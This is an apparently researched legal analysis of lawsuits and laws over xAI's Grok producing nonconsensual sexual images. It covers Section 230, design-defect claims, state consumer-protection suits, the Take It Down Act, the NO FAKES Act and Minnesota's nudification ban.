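A company that loses immunity can still win the case. Roommates.com won four years later, when the Ninth Circuit ruled that the housing laws did not apply to the choice of a housemate.

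### Applying the test to a Grok image

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and tells Grok to show her naked. The model makes the image, and the Grok account posts it on X. The woman sues X and xAI for invading her privacy.

X clearly provides an interactive computer service, and Grok probably does too, because people use it over the internet. Her claim also treats the companies as publishers, because her injury comes from the display of the image to other people. The outcome therefore depends on who provided the information.

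The user supplied the photograph and the instruction, but the woman is suing over the new picture, which is unlawful because it attaches a realistic naked body to her face. The user asked for that body in a few words, and the model produced every visible detail of it, none of which was in the photograph. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in March for three young people in Tennessee, calls such an image "the model's own creation". The edit resembles the deletion of "not" in the Ninth Circuit's example, since both turn harmless content into harmful content.

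xAI's best reply is that Grok is a neutral tool. It follows instructions to change a background or a hat in the same way, and only the user chose the unlawful purpose. The Ninth Circuit accepted something like this in *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), where a stranger had built a fake dating profile of an actress from a site's questionnaire. The site had offered ready-made answers, but the stranger had chosen the harmful ones. The comparison is imperfect because the dating site did not write anything new in response to those choices, while Grok did.

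Facts that have yet to come out could settle the point. If "spicy" mode added nudity without a request, or if xAI's software made requests more explicit before passing them to the model, the company would have contributed to the illegality under any reading of the test. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament who is suing xAI in London, says the company has admitted to the second. According to Claims Journal, she said it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details".

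X has a stronger defense if another user saves the picture and uploads it again, because X is then storing a file that a user provided, which is the situation Section 230 was written for. In 2026, a court held X immune from liability for pornography its users had uploaded. The woman could answer that xAI helped create the picture and remains responsible for it wherever it appears, but that argument is weaker against X, particularly if a court treats the two companies separately.

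### Advertisements written by AI

The closest American ruling so far came in a fraud case, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026). Investors sued Facebook's owner over advertisements for a scheme in which promoters pushed up the price of a Chinese stock and then sold their own shares. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tool for advertisers, which generates new text and images from an advertiser's message.

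Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court for Northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the false promises without the scammers' ideas, but reasoned that the language was "still the creation of Meta" and that generating it was more than hosting. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one way to read the decision: Section 230 does not cover model output that is new rather than copied from something a user or website supplied. Nearly every edited image would be new in this sense.

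On the same day, the same judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over a similar stock fraud. Those investors complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements, not that its AI had helped write them. The judge held that Section 230 protects a company that uses neutral tools to promote other people's content. The two decisions distinguish between making content and spreading it, both of which Grok did.

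*Bouck* is a useful but limited precedent for the people suing xAI. Judge Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and his ruling does not bind other judges, even in his own district. In June he dismissed the case because a federal statute bars many state-law suits over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had escaped Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but the same argument brought their suit within that statute.

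The claims of Grok's victims don't involve securities law, but the First Amendment may pose a similar problem. If an image counts as xAI's own content, xAI can argue that the image is the company's own speech. That defence would be weak for images of real children, and its outcome would be harder to predict for images of adults.

*Bouck* also bears on whether sexual deepfakes are setting the general rules for AI. The first important ruling on liability for AI output came from a securities fraud case, and the deepfake plaintiffs could now use it. A decision in their favour would still matter beyond deepfakes, because an appeals court that applied the material contribution test to Grok would be interpreting statutory language that covers every kind of content, including a chatbot's libels.

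### Arguments over immunity

Writing on Techdirt in 2023, Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued for giving AI developers immunity. She compared a language model to a search engine because it produces nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers from information that other people wrote. Courts have protected search engines when they extract snippets from websites and suggest how to complete a query. She also warned that developers without immunity would face lawsuits over whatever users managed to extract from their models, and that smaller companies would be least able to bear the cost.

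The practical part of this argument is stronger than the legal part. Someone who wants to sue a chatbot company for libel can prompt the chatbot until it produces something libellous, and the company cannot check every answer in advance. But a search snippet repeats words from a website, and the victim can sue whoever wrote them, whereas the naked body in a Grok image has no other author. The user may be anonymous, and the people whose pictures went into the training data did nothing wrong, so immunity would often leave the victim with nobody to sue.

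Section 230's sponsors disagree with Miers. Senator Ron Wyden told the Washington Post in 2023 that the law protects companies that host and organise their users' speech, but does not cover the consequences of a company's own products. Christopher Cox said a company that helps to create the disputed content cannot claim immunity.

The sponsors' opinion deserves some weight because it matches the text they wrote. It is not binding, since judges interpret the law Congress enacted in 1996, not what two members said 27 years later. *Zeran* also shows that courts can extend the provision well beyond its sponsors' immediate concerns. Even so, the statutory definition is difficult for xAI to avoid. A company that shares responsibility for creating an image is a content provider, even when the user is more to blame.

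### Suing over the design

Many plaintiffs try to avoid the argument over authorship by suing over the product's design, as a driver might sue over a car with a badly placed fuel tank. The Tennessee plaintiffs bring two design-defect claims, one for negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless, and one for strict liability, which does not.

Such claims can also overcome a Section 230 defense at its second element. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat, saying the app's filter that displayed the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case continue because Snap could have met its duty to design a safe product without monitoring what anyone posted. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the same court rejected design claims against an anonymous messaging app whose users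 had bullied teenagers, because the alleged defect amounted to a failure to moderate messages. Much will depend on whether judges treat Grok's missing filters as a flaw in the product's design or as a failure to moderate.

California law offers two ways to prove a design defect. One is the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The test suits simple failures, such as a ladder that collapses, but it fits Grok less well because the user got what he wanted and the injured person was a bystander. California allows bystanders to sue for strict liability, but a jury would have to decide what an ordinary person expects of an image generator, and most people have no settled expectation.

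Under the second test, which compares risk with utility, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The comparison takes into account how likely and serious the harm is and what a safer design would cost. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Many other states put more of the burden on the plaintiff, who must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have prevented or reduced the harm without ruining the product.

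The victims' lawyers, Berger Montague and Lieff Cabraser, describe alternatives that they say other AI companies already use. Developers can remove sexual images from the training data, hire outsiders to attack the safeguards before release, reject dangerous requests, and run a second program that checks each picture before the user sees it. Evidence that competitors sell popular image generators with these protections would make it hard for xAI to call them impractical, but it would not prove that the protections would have stopped a particular image. The South Carolina complaint's claim that with proper filters the deepfakes "would never have been created" is too strong, since determined users get past filters on other products too.

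The Tennessee complaint makes the more ambitious claim that nobody can stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from also making CSAM. If a jury believed this, the only safe design would be one that produces no sexual content. xAI could answer that such a design would also deprive adults of lawful content, and the comparison of risk and utility would become a dispute about the value of AI pornography.

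Two older limits on product liability could still defeat these claims. Courts developed product liability for physical goods that cause physical injuries, but a sexual deepfake mostly harms a person's dignity, privacy and mental health. Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who became badly ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because product liability did not extend to the information in a book. A 2026 proposal in the North Carolina Law Review nonetheless favours manufacturer liability.

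### The Character.AI ruling

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida chatbot case, is the main authority for treating an AI system as a product. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, took his own life in 2024. The company based its motion to dismiss on the First Amendment and product law, and the judge decided those issues in an order of May 2025. Some accounts wrongly describe the order as a ruling on Section 230, but it cannot serve as a precedent for denying an AI company immunity under that law.

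Judge Anne Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product liability claims over features of the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not over the content of a conversation as such. On free speech, she said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed either conclusion.

The distinction between design and expression is harder to apply to Grok. The missing age check in *Garcia* was a fault that existed before the chatbot produced any text. In a deepfake case, the missing filter is also part of the design, but the injury comes entirely from the content of the picture. A judge could treat the claim as one about the filter and let it proceed, or as one about expression and dismiss it. Victims have the better argument, because they object to what the product does to a photograph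 of them, not to any idea the picture conveys.

### Where the private suits stand

The oldest class action, *Doe v. xAI*, began on January 23, 2026, in San José. The plaintiff wants to represent everyone in the same position, and three more people have joined the suit. Two of them posted ordinary photographs on X in the first days of January and found altered versions within a day or two, according to KQED. The third says that her father used Grok on pictures of her as a minor and that the results never appeared on X. Her case is a clearer test of the model's role because it doesn't involve distribution by X.

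After nearly a year of litigation, the court has issued only procedural rulings. In July, the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret. xAI asked the court to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings, or to send it to Texas, where X's terms of service require users to sue. The plaintiffs replied that xAI had not shown they agreed to those terms. On September 28 the judge refused both requests, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported.

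The Tennessee plaintiffs filed their separate class action in the same court. Their lawyers later added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which released open-weight image models. One of the new plaintiffs is a Wyoming woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit images, according to Michigan Public (2026). Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that another class action, filed in August, accuses xAI of training Grok on its own abusive output.

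The Tennessee complaint also relies on laws that let victims of child exploitation and trafficking recover damages, but Section 230 may still bar these claims. Its exception for federal criminal law generally does not cover civil suits, even those based on a criminal statute. FOSTA added an exception for civil trafficking claims, but the Ninth Circuit applies it only if the website's own conduct violated the criminal trafficking law. The exception for intellectual property does not cover claims under California's right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their likeness, because the Ninth Circuit limits that exception to federal law. The victims therefore cannot easily avoid the question of who created the images.

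Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok made nude images of her, some of them from pictures taken when she was a child. In January, a federal judge denied her an emergency order against the company and asked why the case should not go to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). The judge later ordered the transfer, and in July refused to delay it while St. Clair petitioned an appeals court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

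The dispute over location could affect the law itself. Federal judges in Texas follow Fifth Circuit precedent, so *Roommates.com* does not bind them. If the California and Texas cases both reach appeals courts, those courts could disagree about generative AI and Section 230, which would give the Supreme Court a strong reason to take up the issue.

Asato brought her claim in London, where American immunity does not apply. She relies on privacy and data protection law and wants an order forcing the company to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. The company replies that the pictures it left online reveal nothing private because viewers would recognise them as fictitious. It also says that it "did not determine the content" of the users' prompts. This is the same neutral-tool argument, and an English judge may have to rule on it before an American judge does.

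### The states sue over safety promises

Oregon and Virginia sued under their consumer protection laws on November 23, 2026. By then xAI had become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and had changed its name to SpaceXAI and later to SpaceXSI. Both states accuse the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards. The City of Baltimore had filed its own consumer protection case, *Complaint* (2026), in March.

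Oregon goes further than Virginia by also arguing that offering Grok at all without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). This is close to a design-defect claim, but brought by the state instead of the injured person. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, while Virginia's limit is $2,500. Oregon also wants the court to count every misleading statement separately. Both states want court orders against further violations, which could force changes to Grok.

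Claims about broken promises have an advantage over most of the private claims because a company's statements about its own product are its own content, so Section 230 offers little protection. The Ninth Circuit took this view in the *Yolo* case, where it rejected the design claims but let users sue over the app's promise to unmask bullies. A state suing over broken promises also does not need a victim who can prove which image caused which injury.

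The states must still show that the companies said something specific enough to mislead. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon relies partly on X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. Judge Seeborg rejected a related argument in *Bouck*. He read Meta's ban on fraudulent advertisements as a duty on its users, and its statements about preventing fraud as aspirations. The companies will probably make the comparison even though that part of his ruling concerned breach of contract, and consumer protection law uses the broader test of whether a statement would mislead people.

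Oregon also points to reports that companies must send to a national clearinghouse when they find suspected child exploitation. Reports from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The increase fits the state's account, but companies also file more reports when they look harder, so it does not prove that the amount of illegal material nearly doubled. It is more damaging that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted from 2025 onwards, because the rest lacked necessary information.

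The Grok cases could most easily affect the rest of AI through consumer protection law. The statutes cover products of every kind, and neither state needs a rule about sexual images to win. If a court held that "zero tolerance" was a misleading description of weak filters, any AI company that advertised its safeguards against fraud, self-harm or cyberattacks would have to check that they worked as described. If the ruling covered only misleading statements, a company could instead comply by promising less. That would not be enough if a court accepted Oregon's claim that weak safeguards are unlawful in themselves.

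### Blaming the users

xAI told the states that people who made such images broke its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It says that it tightened Grok's protections promptly and that its software now screens every prompt and output. In July it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make CSAM. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that xAI was also facing suits that argued the company was responsible. Techdirt drew the same contrast in its headline, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

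Users are also at fault, but that does not defeat most of the claims against xAI. Under Section 230, the same content can have more than one provider. Under product liability law, manufacturers should plan for misuse they can foresee, and xAI could hardly call this misuse unforeseeable after the first days of January. Blaming users is more useful to xAI when damages are divided, since a jury can assign part of the blame to the person who typed the request. The argument is strongest where a user defeated a serious safeguard and weakest where Grok did what a stranger asked in a public reply.

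## The Take It Down Act and removal within 48 hours

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) offers victims a quicker remedy than waiting years for the Grok lawsuits to end. It requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act also makes publishing such images a federal crime, but it puts few duties on the companies whose models generate them. A pending bill, the NO FAKES Act, would extend removal duties to realistic AI replicas of anyone's face or voice, so it is a good test of whether this approach is spreading beyond sexual imagery.

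### The crimes

Congress placed the new crimes in section 223 of the Communications Act, which had also contained the 1996 indecency bans. The new crimes cover anyone who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person. If the image is real and shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy. If it is synthetic, they must prove that the person did not consent to publication. In both cases, the publisher must have intended or caused harm. The crimes do not cover images of public concern, or of anything the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

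The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. In cases involving images of minors, prosecutors must prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Older, harsher laws cover CSAM, but these provisions can cover images of children that fall outside its legal definitions, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime.

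The act calls a synthetic image a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". An obvious cartoon does not qualify. A realistic picture that Grok posted under its own name is a harder case, because viewers could tell from the account that it was fake. The picture qualifies if only its appearance matters, but if context matters too, xAI could reuse the argument it made in London that viewers would recognise the images as fictitious.

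The act also uses the definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute, which covers only images that show nudity or sexual conduct. Many of the pictures Grok made in January put women in bikinis or underwear, so they generally fall outside both the act's crimes and its removal duty.

### Following one request

A social network is a "covered platform" under the Take It Down Act because it serves the public and mainly provides a forum for content from users. The definition also includes sites that publish nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. It excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly offer material they select themselves. IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* reads the definition as applying to each service separately, so a retailer that ran a photo-sharing app would have to comply for that app.

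The woman, or someone she authorises, sends a signed written request. It must show where the picture is, give contact details and briefly state a good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. She does not have to swear an oath or prove her identity. Once the platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

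To find copies, the platform can compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file, and compare it with the hashes of other files without anyone looking at the pictures again. With a cryptographic hash, identical files always produce the same string, and different files almost never do. But changing a single pixel or saving the picture in another format produces a different string, so this method misses even trivially altered copies.

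A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized or compressed copy gets a similar hash, and the platform counts hashes that are close enough as a match. Heavy cropping can defeat this method. A looser threshold finds more copies but also flags more innocent pictures. The word "identical" suggests that the act requires only exact matching, though a platform may do more. The act also does not expressly require platforms to block later uploads.

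Generative AI widens this gap because anyone with the original clothed photograph can make a new fake. The new fake will not match the hash of the old one, so the woman must file another request.

An FTC notice reprinted in Hays Post (2026) also refers victims to StopNCII.org, a service that computes hashes on the victim's device and shares only the hashes with participating companies. Those companies can use the hashes to block copies before anyone sees them, but only on their own platforms.

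If the platform does nothing for 48 hours, the woman can complain to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The act does not give her a right to sue the platform. The FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, including from nonprofit organisations, which are usually outside its authority.

### Enforcement since May 2026

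The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, a year after President Trump signed the act. Shortly before, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. On May 19, the FTC (2026) opened a complaints website. The next day, it warned 12 companies offering nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law by not giving victims a way to request removal.

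The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the act by early December. This is weak evidence on whether platforms are complying, because half a year is a short time for an investigation and X's conduct in January came before the removal duty took effect.

The Justice Department has moved faster, and in June it seized websites that had published sexual deepfakes of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reported that by July federal prosecutors had cited the act in a flurry of cases, some of which raised serious questions. These cases are about people who publish images, so they do little to settle what legal duties AI companies have.

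### False requests, encryption and politics

The removal duty is broader than the crimes. A prosecutor must show that a picture is not a matter of public concern, but a person who requests removal does not have to. Unlike copyright law, the act has no counter-notice and no penalty for false requests. It also protects platforms from liability for removing a picture in good faith when the facts make unlawful publication apparent, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. Platforms therefore have an incentive to remove whatever anyone complains about, which the judges in *Zeran* feared. Someone could exploit this to get a competitor's lawful pornography removed, or a newsworthy photograph that contains nudity.

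Supporters of the act answer that speed matters more here than in copyright disputes, because a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake, but nobody can recall one that has spread. Under the copyright procedure, a victim might have to sue within two or three weeks to keep the picture offline, possibly against an anonymous abuser. This is a good reason not to copy that procedure exactly, but it does not explain why the act lacks a penalty for knowingly false requests, which would put little burden on honest victims. Victims' groups were divided. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American charity that campaigns against NCII, supported the criminal provisions but warned before the act passed that people could misuse the removal system.

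Encrypted messaging raises a separate problem. The act exempts email but not messaging, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging among the services the act may cover, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. A company that uses end-to-end encryption cannot read its users' messages, so it cannot search them for copies of a reported image. Critics fear that such companies will weaken their encryption or scan files on users' phones. The companies could reasonably argue that a private message is not "published" and that they do not "know" of copies they cannot see, but a cautious company might not want to be the first to test those arguments.

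Critics also worry that the FTC will favour the president's friends. In March 2025, Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Later that month he dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners. The act covers only intimate images, which limits this danger because most political satire contains none, but the agency could still pursue one platform and ignore another. Its letters so far do not show such a pattern, as they went to large companies, including X, and to obscure nudification sites.

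### When the government orders a search

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford legal researcher, argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that forcing companies to look for illegal images can make it harder to convict the people who share them. She was criticising a settlement with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. The FTC and Utah had accused Aylo of hosting thousands of items of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery while claiming to ban them. Aylo agreed to pay Utah $5 million and to monitor its sites for such material, and a federal judge approved the order in September 2025.

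The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires it to get a warrant, but it does not restrict private companies. If a platform chooses to scan uploads and reports what it finds, prosecutors can generally use the evidence. If the government compels the scan, a court may decide that the platform acted as the government's agent and that every scan was a warrantless search. The judge could then exclude the images from the trial. Federal law avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the CSAM they find but not to look for it.

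Pfefferkorn's reasoning is sound, but the headline's claim that accused offenders "will walk free" is too strong. A defendant would have to persuade a judge that the order turned Aylo into a government agent and that he had a right to privacy in the file. That right is hard to argue for a video posted on a public website, but much easier for private messages or cloud storage.

The Take It Down Act also compels a search, but only for copies of a picture that someone has reported, so the risk is smaller. Requiring AI companies to scan every conversation for CSAM or planned cyberattacks would be riskier, because people's conversations with a chatbot are usually private. This problem from CSAM prosecutions could limit how far governments can require AI companies to monitor their users for any crime.

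### Companies that only generate images

The act applies poorly to an AI company that makes an image and shows it only to the user who asked for it. The act's crimes require publication, so making the image is not enough. The removal duty applies to images published on a platform, and a private image generator is not mainly a forum for users' content.

The FTC has tried to bring nudification sites within the act. In a warning letter, the agency cites the definition of a covered platform and objects to the lack of a removal process for images "appearing on the platform". Its best argument is probably that these sites make nonconsensual intimate images available as a regular part of their business. But the agency says the letter is not a formal finding, and a site could reply that it publishes nothing. The argument would be weaker still against a general-purpose image editor, unless the editor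 displayed users' results in a public gallery.

The Act applies more easily to Grok when it posts on X, because X is clearly a covered platform and must remove the picture on request. But X can comply by deleting each picture after a complaint, without changing the model.

The criminal part of the act extends an existing defence to the new crimes. The defence protects companies that merely provide access to a network, but it does not cover creating the content, so an AI company whose chatbot publishes a deepfake would have trouble using it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company published the picture knowingly, which is difficult when software responds to millions of requests.

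### The NO FAKES Act as a test of spread

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a federal property right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The right would cover a singer's cloned voice or a fake video of a politician as well as a sexual deepfake, and could last up to 70 years after death. Labelling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

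The bill would require platforms to remove an unauthorised replica as soon as feasible after a notice, whereas the Take It Down Act sets a 48-hour limit. User-content platforms would also have to remove later uploads whose hashes matched the reported file, a duty the Take It Down Act does not clearly impose. The bill does more to discourage false claims by setting damages of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false notice. A user could file a counter-notice, but would need a notary to witness the signature. A platform that made no good-faith effort to follow the procedure could owe up to $750,000 per work.

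Companies would not be liable under the bill merely for offering general-purpose generators. They could be liable for products designed or marketed mainly to copy "a specifically identified individual" without permission. That would include a voice generator built to imitate one singer, but might not include a nudification tool that works on anyone. The bill would therefore extend removal duties much more widely than liability for models. It would also count as intellectual property law under its own terms, so Section 230 would not block claims under it.

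The Take It Down Act may have given the broader NO FAKES Act political support, but it did not supply the bill's basic design. The Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act* (2026) presents the bill as building on the earlier law's momentum. But the bill goes back to a 2023 discussion draft, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), and Senator Ted Cruz first introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024. The bill's counter-notice also follows copyright law, as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains.

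The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on June 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On September 30, its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz blocked the request with a single objection. He had voted for the bill in committee but argued on the floor that it might restrict satire and the AI-generated videos that Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). An attempt to combine the bill with children's online safety rules and federal preemption of state AI laws had also failed.

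The bill exempts news, satire and parody unless the replica shows sexually explicit conduct. Cruz's concern is still reasonable, because a platform would have to judge whether a video was satire and could avoid the risk of judging wrongly by removing it. His own act creates the same danger, but mostly for nude images, which few politicians want to defend. That difference helps explain why Congress passed his act and not the other bill.

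A bill can still become law after one senator's objection blocks it. Cory Booker blocked the Take It Down Act in the same way, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*, and it became law in the next Congress. As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have passed the NO FAKES Act. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

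## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and the free-speech challenge

The Take It Down Act mostly does not apply to an AI company until someone publishes a sexual deepfake. In May 2026, Minnesota became the first state to forbid companies to let people make such images at all. xAI sued in July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, and on October 2 a federal appeals court suspended enforcement without giving reasons. No court has yet decided whether a state can ban an AI tool because of the pictures it produces. Such a decision could affect much more than sexual deepfakes, because it may depend on whether the First Amendment protects AI tools and their output.

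### What the statute prohibits

At a committee hearing in February, three women testified that a man they knew had used AI to turn photographs of them and dozens of others into pornography. The bill later passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to *Elon Musk's AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban* (Griffith, 2026).

The act, published as the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who owns or controls a "website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not let a user access, download or use the service to "nudify" an image or video, or nudify one for the user. The act also bans advertising such a service. It does not punish the user who asks for the image, and it does not mention artificial intelligence.

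To nudify an image means to alter or generate it so that it shows an intimate part that did not appear in an original image of an identifiable person. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person depicted. This definition fits an edited photograph better than a picture generated from a written description, because the generated picture may have no original.

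The act takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's law on criminal sexual conduct, which lists the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast", as quoted in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. The list makes sense in a law about touching, but when applied to pictures it includes much of what a swimsuit leaves uncovered, and arguably a man's bare chest. But this breadth also helps victims, because it covers many of the bikini pictures Grok made in January that fall outside the Take It Down Act.

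The state does not have to prove that the person shown objected, that anyone published the image, or that the company knew about it. A company could be liable even if it had tried to stop its users from making such images, as Jeff Kosseff, the historian of Section 230, explained in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

The act exempts services that require technical skill from the user, which it defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". People can therefore still paint a nude body by hand in an image editor. The exemption depends on what the service requires, so it does not cover a tool that anyone could operate, even when a professional artist uses it. Courts may find the exemption hard to apply to software that offers both manual brushes and one-click AI editing.

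A person shown in a nudified image can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use", and the money goes to services for crime victims.

xAI gave the example of a service whose users make 100,000 prohibited images, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law* (2026). At the maximum penalty, 100,000 times $500,000 comes to $50 billion. A judge could impose far less, but even one percent of that would be $500 million. SpaceX has set aside only slightly more than this for possible losses in lawsuits over Grok and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

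The act also states that it does not change Section 230. If a court held that users alone provide Grok's images, federal immunity under Section 230 could block much of the Minnesota law, even if the First Amendment allowed it. xAI's suit nevertheless relies on the First Amendment, the only legal basis listed in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, an entry in the case tracker AI Challenge Watch.

### From the first denial to the October injunction

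xAI filed its suit against Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, five days before the law took effect. Two days later it asked for an emergency order against enforcement. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. As Frank (2026) explained in his *Order*, the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

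xAI then sought a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law during the lawsuit. Courts consider four factors: the challenger's chance of winning, whether it would suffer harm that money cannot later repair, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would cause, and the public interest. On September 4 Frank refused again, without deciding who was likely to win. He found no irreparable harm and thought the balance tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

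Frank acknowledged that the constitutional issues were complex and promised to examine them fully, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The state had already asked him to dismiss the whole case, and he must consider those issues to decide that request. His ruling therefore gives Minnesota little support on free speech.

The state's best evidence of delay was the challenge to another Minnesota law, a ban on prediction markets due to take effect on the same day. Opponents of that ban sued at once and got a ruling before August 1. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, had also taken delay seriously in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about election deepfakes. The challenger there had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During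 Lawsuit* (2026). Three months is much shorter, and Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objected that last-minute challenges to such laws are common and that the possible penalties were enormous.

Frank also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. The Eighth Circuit suspended the law on October 2. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

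Appeals courts normally weigh the challenger's chance of winning before they grant such an injunction, so the judges probably saw some merit in xAI's case. But it is unclear from the order whether they disagreed with Frank about the delay, the harm or free speech. As of early December, neither court appears to have ruled on the constitutional questions. Since xAI sued only the attorney general, the injunction probably does not stop victims from suing under the act.

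### What xAI changed in Minnesota

xAI had already changed Grok by the time Frank ruled in September. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI told the court it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added other restrictions there. The company also said that moderation of these users' image-editing prompts had risen by more than 10 percent. That figure does not separate abusive requests from lawful ones, so it cannot show how much legitimate speech the law suppressed.

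These changes weakened xAI's claim of irreparable harm. The state argued that a company that can switch a feature off in one place would suffer little harm by complying. The changes also raise doubts about xAI's existing safeguards, because xAI would have had little left to disable if they had worked. Its terms already prohibited nudifying real people, and it told the appeals court that Grok's image tool had "rigorous protections" against this, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

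### Whose speech the law restricts

The *Garcia* ruling in Florida left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Kosseff names three parties who might have free-speech rights when someone uses AI: the company, the person who writes the prompt, and the person who receives the result, since the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information. Kosseff expects courts to protect some combination of the three.

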